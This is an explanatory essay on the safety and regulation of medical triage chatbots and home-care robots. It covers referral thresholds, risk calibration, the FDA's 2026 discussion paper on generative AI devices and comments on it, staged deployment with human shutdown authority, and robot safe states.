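If a miss is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the machine should refer patients whose chance of serious illness is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Suppose a patient has a 2% chance, and an unnecessary referral counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.98 for referral and 1.98 for reassurance, so the machine should refer.

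A 1% referral threshold is demanding because between 4% and 7% of the chest pain patients whom Dutch general practitioners see have an acute coronary syndrome. A machine would have to refer every patient with chest pain unless their answers brought the probability below 1%, and a chatbot would have no examination or ECG to help rule the condition out.

The threshold also depends on who decides how much worse a miss is than an unnecessary referral. If a miss is judged nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%, and if it is judged 999 times as bad, it falls to 0.1%. A developer has a reason to choose a very low threshold if they fear lawsuits and other people pay for the unnecessary referrals.

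#### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. If a system reports a fifth of the true probability, a patient with a 4% risk gets an estimate of 0.8%, and the system does not refer her. The expected loss from that decision is 3.96, about four times the 0.96 from a referral.

Underestimates of risk are hard to detect near a 1% referral threshold. If a system puts the risk of serious illness at 0.5% for each of 1,000 patients, about five should turn out to be seriously ill, compared with about ten if the true risk is 1%. A count of seven would fit either figure about equally well, so a developer needs several thousand patients with known outcomes to tell whether the system is reassuring people it should refer. A chatbot's stated confidence in its advice can't replace a risk estimate, because it doesn't measure how likely the patient is to be seriously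 ill.

#### When no human is available

The formula assumes that referral leads to care. Let *a* be the chance that a seriously ill patient who gets a referral reaches help in time. Referral then prevents the loss only in that share of cases, and the threshold becomes *C1*/(*C1* + *aC2*). If *a* is 10%, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. The machine would then advise a woman with a 5% risk to stay at home, although her risk has not changed. If *a* is zero, it would never refer anyone.

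A machine in that position should tell her that the symptoms may be serious, rather than present "stay at home" as reassurance. It should also explain what she can do at home and name the nearest place that might help, so that she can decide whether the journey is worth attempting.

The system can also refer more people than staff can handle. In the example of 10,000 users, it raised 1,080 alarms. If a nurse line can take only 500 calls a day, more than half of those people will wait, including some of the 90 who are actually ill. The service then needs more nurses or a way to put the most urgent callers first, and ordering callers by urgency again depends on good probabilities.

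### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it. Formal policy could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

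The FDA suggests grading each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information that doesn't direct the user, to giving information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the FDA's example of two actions that differ mainly in potential harm. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

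Adding "talk to your doctor" to a chatbot's instruction would not make the FDA count it as less directive, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to judge an answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency also raises the problem of conversations that start with general information and become more directive as they go on.

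#### Tests before sale and monitoring after

Regulators usually test software on a representative sample of inputs. The FDA thinks this may be impractical for generative AI because there are too many possible inputs and outputs (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency therefore borrows from the way medicine qualifies doctors.

A device would first undergo the equivalent of an exam. Innolitics lists ten areas that the FDA might test, depending on the device. They include how quickly it escalates a case as the patient gets worse, whether it asks follow-up questions, whether it sounds sure when the evidence is disputed, and whether it refuses too often. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using old patient records, a trial in a clinic where the device's output doesn't affect care, actors playing patients,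 clinicians' judgements of real cases, or a full clinical study. Both stages would test the finished product, not just the model inside it, which matters because a product's hidden instructions can change its accuracy considerably, as the Macquarie team found.

After sale, the developer might repeat the exam at set intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA has also asked whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring and, if so, how to test those systems.

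The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI. A government spokeswoman told MedTech Dive that none of them uses generative AI. Innolitics counts one, made by UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. It says a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol governs the treatment, so the disagreement may be over what counts as a generative AI device.

#### Three machines on the two axes

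The table applies the two axes to a chatbot, an eye-disease detector and a medicine-dispensing robot. The FDA did not make these placements. The axes still fit a detector such as LumineticsCore, although it doesn't use generative AI.

| Machine and task | Independence | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, asked about a mild rash | Information, directive if it recommends a treatment | Limited |
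| Chatbot, asked about chest pain | Information that directs action | Severe |
| Eye-disease detector | Fully autonomous action | Moderate, because the disease is usually slow but can cost a patient her sight |
| Robot that dispenses a vitamin | Fully autonomous action | Limited |
| Robot that dispenses a blood thinner | Fully autonomous action | Severe |

The detector ranks as more independent than the chatbot because the FDA treats assigning a diagnosis as an action. But for a man alone at home with chest pain, the chatbot is in practice as independent as the detector, and a wrong answer from it could do more harm.

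The robot's place on the first axis depends on what it decides. A box that releases pills at times a pharmacist has set makes no medical decision, but a robot does if it judges whether a woman has already taken today's tablet. Once she swallows a tablet, nobody can take it back.

#### Objections from doctors, patients and industry

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The comments include the doctors' call to hold developers responsible, which Vaidya reported. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals had made a similar argument in response to an earlier FDA request, saying that many of them lack the resources for monitoring.

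Many doctors also oppose using medical AI without physician oversight. In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies meant to keep that oversight in place (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). Physician oversight is an imperfect safeguard, but without it a developer has to show that something else catches the dangerous mistakes.

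Patient advocates object that the plan would leave out chatbots that companies don't market for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots regardless of how companies market them. This is probably the plan's most serious gap, since a company could avoid both the exam and the monitoring by disclaiming any medical purpose.

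Ruttenberg (2026), an autism advocate, complains in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* that the paper never mentions neurodivergent users. Dementia raises a similar problem. A product could pass tests with users who have many different accents and reading levels and still fail someone who forgets the question before answering it.

Industry's complaints are mostly about vagueness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but says that neither manufacturers nor FDA reviewers could place a device on them consistently. It also fears that with sharp boundaries, a small difference in how a company describes its product would bring a much heavier burden, so companies would design products to stay under a boundary instead of to reduce risk. It objects to the term "competency" because it suggests a general ability. That objection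 is sound, since ChatGPT Health did far better on strokes than on asthma.

The Chamber is less convincing when it argues that software for patients should not automatically count as riskier. It says the risk depends on who reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and how well qualified they are. At home there is usually no qualified reviewer, so by that test the risk is higher.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), by the device regulation specialist Lenz, raises a more basic problem, which is that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should derive a pass mark for a product whose outputs vary. Without a pass mark, a developer could run all the tests and still not know whether an 8% under-triage rate is good enough.

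### A staged path to autonomy

A developer could combine these methods into four stages, each giving the machine more independence. Utah's prescription pilots already plan for the last three.

| Stage | Who relies on the output | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody | Errors on real cases |
| Review of every case | A clinician, who decides | Disagreements, and which side was right |
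| Review of samples | The patient | Rarer errors and gradual changes |
| Independent action | The patient | Injuries, if follow-up and reporting work |

In silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, the system processes real cases but nobody sees its answers until later. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a developer would need about 300 emergencies in a row without a miss, or about 30,000 users if 1% of them have an emergency. A system that misses 8% of emergencies would fail this test much sooner, with its first miss after about 1,250 users on average.

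Silent running suits a program that reads X-rays better than one that holds conversations. A chatbot that listens in on a nurse's telephone line gets the answers to her questions without having to ask any itself. It could do well in that test and still fail with a patient at home because it doesn't ask about insulin. Actors playing patients could test whether the chatbot asks the right questions, but neither method shows what real patients do with its advice.

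When clinicians begin reviewing every case, they should record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, and phone some of the patients. The developer should set the standard for moving to the next stage in advance, and set a separate standard for dangerous errors, because a high overall rate of agreement can hide a few fatal errors.

Once reviewers stop seeing every case, it matters which cases they read. In the example of 10,000 users, ten of the 8,920 people who got the all-clear are missed patients, so a reviewer who picks all-clears at random finds, on average, one miss in every 892. Suppose half of the misses are among the 446 all-clears closest to the referral threshold. A reviewer who reads only those finds about one miss in every 89. But she will never find the patients whom the machine wrongly rated as very safe, so part of the sample should still be random.

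Before the machine acts independently, a named person must have the authority and the means to stop it, and the developer must have tested that this works. The error levels at which she must stop it have to be agreed in advance. There must also be a plan for patients who are waiting for an answer. Shutting down a prescription renewal service could leave people without their blood pressure tablets, so doctors have to be ready to take over the queue, and a rehearsal would show whether they can.

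A new model should go back to an earlier stage. But if the company that sells the medical product rents the model from another developer, it may not know that the model has changed. Innolitics has proposed repeating a standard test every night to catch such changes. This could detect a sudden fall in accuracy within a day, but only on the kinds of cases in the test.

### What a home robot needs besides

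A chatbot can usually stop by sending the user to a human, but a robot may be holding an object or a person when it fails. For each task, the robot needs a safe state in which it can wait for help without adding to the danger.

| Task | Safe state | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding | Show the reminder on a screen and record that nobody confirmed it | Ring if the task matters |
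| Dispensing medicine | Keep the dose locked away | Decide whether to give it before the delay becomes harmful |
| Fetching | Stop, and put the object down away from the walkway | Collect it |
| Supporting a person's weight | Lower the person slowly onto a bed or chair | Come to the house |
| Monitoring | Announce that monitoring has stopped | Check on the person another way |

Doing nothing isn't always safe, as the medicine row shows. If the robot can't tell whether a man has taken his blood thinner, locking the box prevents a double dose, but he could have a stroke if it stays locked for days. Each drug needs its own limit on how long the box can stay locked, which a clinician or pharmacist should set before the robot arrives. The abilities the FDA suggests testing in AI systems that act on their own include pausing for a human before taking an irreversible step, and handing over a tablet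 should count as one.

The robot should also check that the safe state is available before it starts. It shouldn't start lifting a patient if its battery is low or there is no chair behind him. An emergency button should send the robot to the safe state instead of cutting the power, and a person on the floor should be able to reach the button.

Every safe state a robot can fall back to eventually depends on a person who can be reached. If a daughter and a neighbour each answer within ten minutes 80% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, at least one answers in that time 96% of the time. But both are usually asleep at three in the morning, so the true figure is lowest when a fall may be hardest for anyone else to notice. A robot that dispenses risky drugs or lifts people therefore also needs a staffed line and somebody nearby with a key.

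A broken robot may be unable to report that it has broken. A working robot could therefore send a signal every minute, and staff on the phone line could call the house if the signals stopped. If the internet failed once a week, this would lead to about 50 unnecessary calls a year, which most families could probably tolerate. It would also have alerted staff to the man who unplugged his robot for two days. All of this is sensible engineering, but there is little evidence of how well it works in homes.

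### The cost of waiting

Every stage of testing takes time, and people without a doctor may be worse off while they wait. According to WSGR, the FDA has asked whether it should sometimes compare a device with delayed care or no care. That is the fair comparison for people without a doctor, but it would also allow a weaker product to reach everyone else.

In the worked example of a million queries a day, a chatbot that under-triaged 10% of emergencies cut injuries from 150 a day to 100. On the same invented assumptions, one that under-triaged 50% would raise them to 200. Delaying a good chatbot for a 60-day test would therefore lead to 3,000 injuries that it would have prevented. Releasing a bad one untested would cause 3,000 extra injuries if monitoring took 60 days to expose the fault, and about 18,000 if it took a year.

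The case for early release therefore depends on how fast the monitoring works. Innolitics favours less evidence before sale and more afterwards, because a study before sale tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics sells services to such companies, but its argument about versions is good. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA is now testing the idea in a small pilot called TEMPO, which exempts some digital health products from authorisation before sale while their makers collect data from real use.

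Delaying a medical product also does less harm when people already have an alternative. A woman who can't see a doctor can ask a general chatbot, whatever the FDA decides about medical devices. If regulators hold back a tested product, she loses only its advantage over the chatbot. That advantage could still be large, so very strict rules for medical products might leave her with the less safe option.

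Staged release can also give patients some of the benefit sooner, because in the second stage they already get an answer that a clinician has checked. At five minutes a case, one clinician working remotely could check 96 people a day in a district that has no doctor. She couldn't examine them, but she could ring those whose answers worried her.
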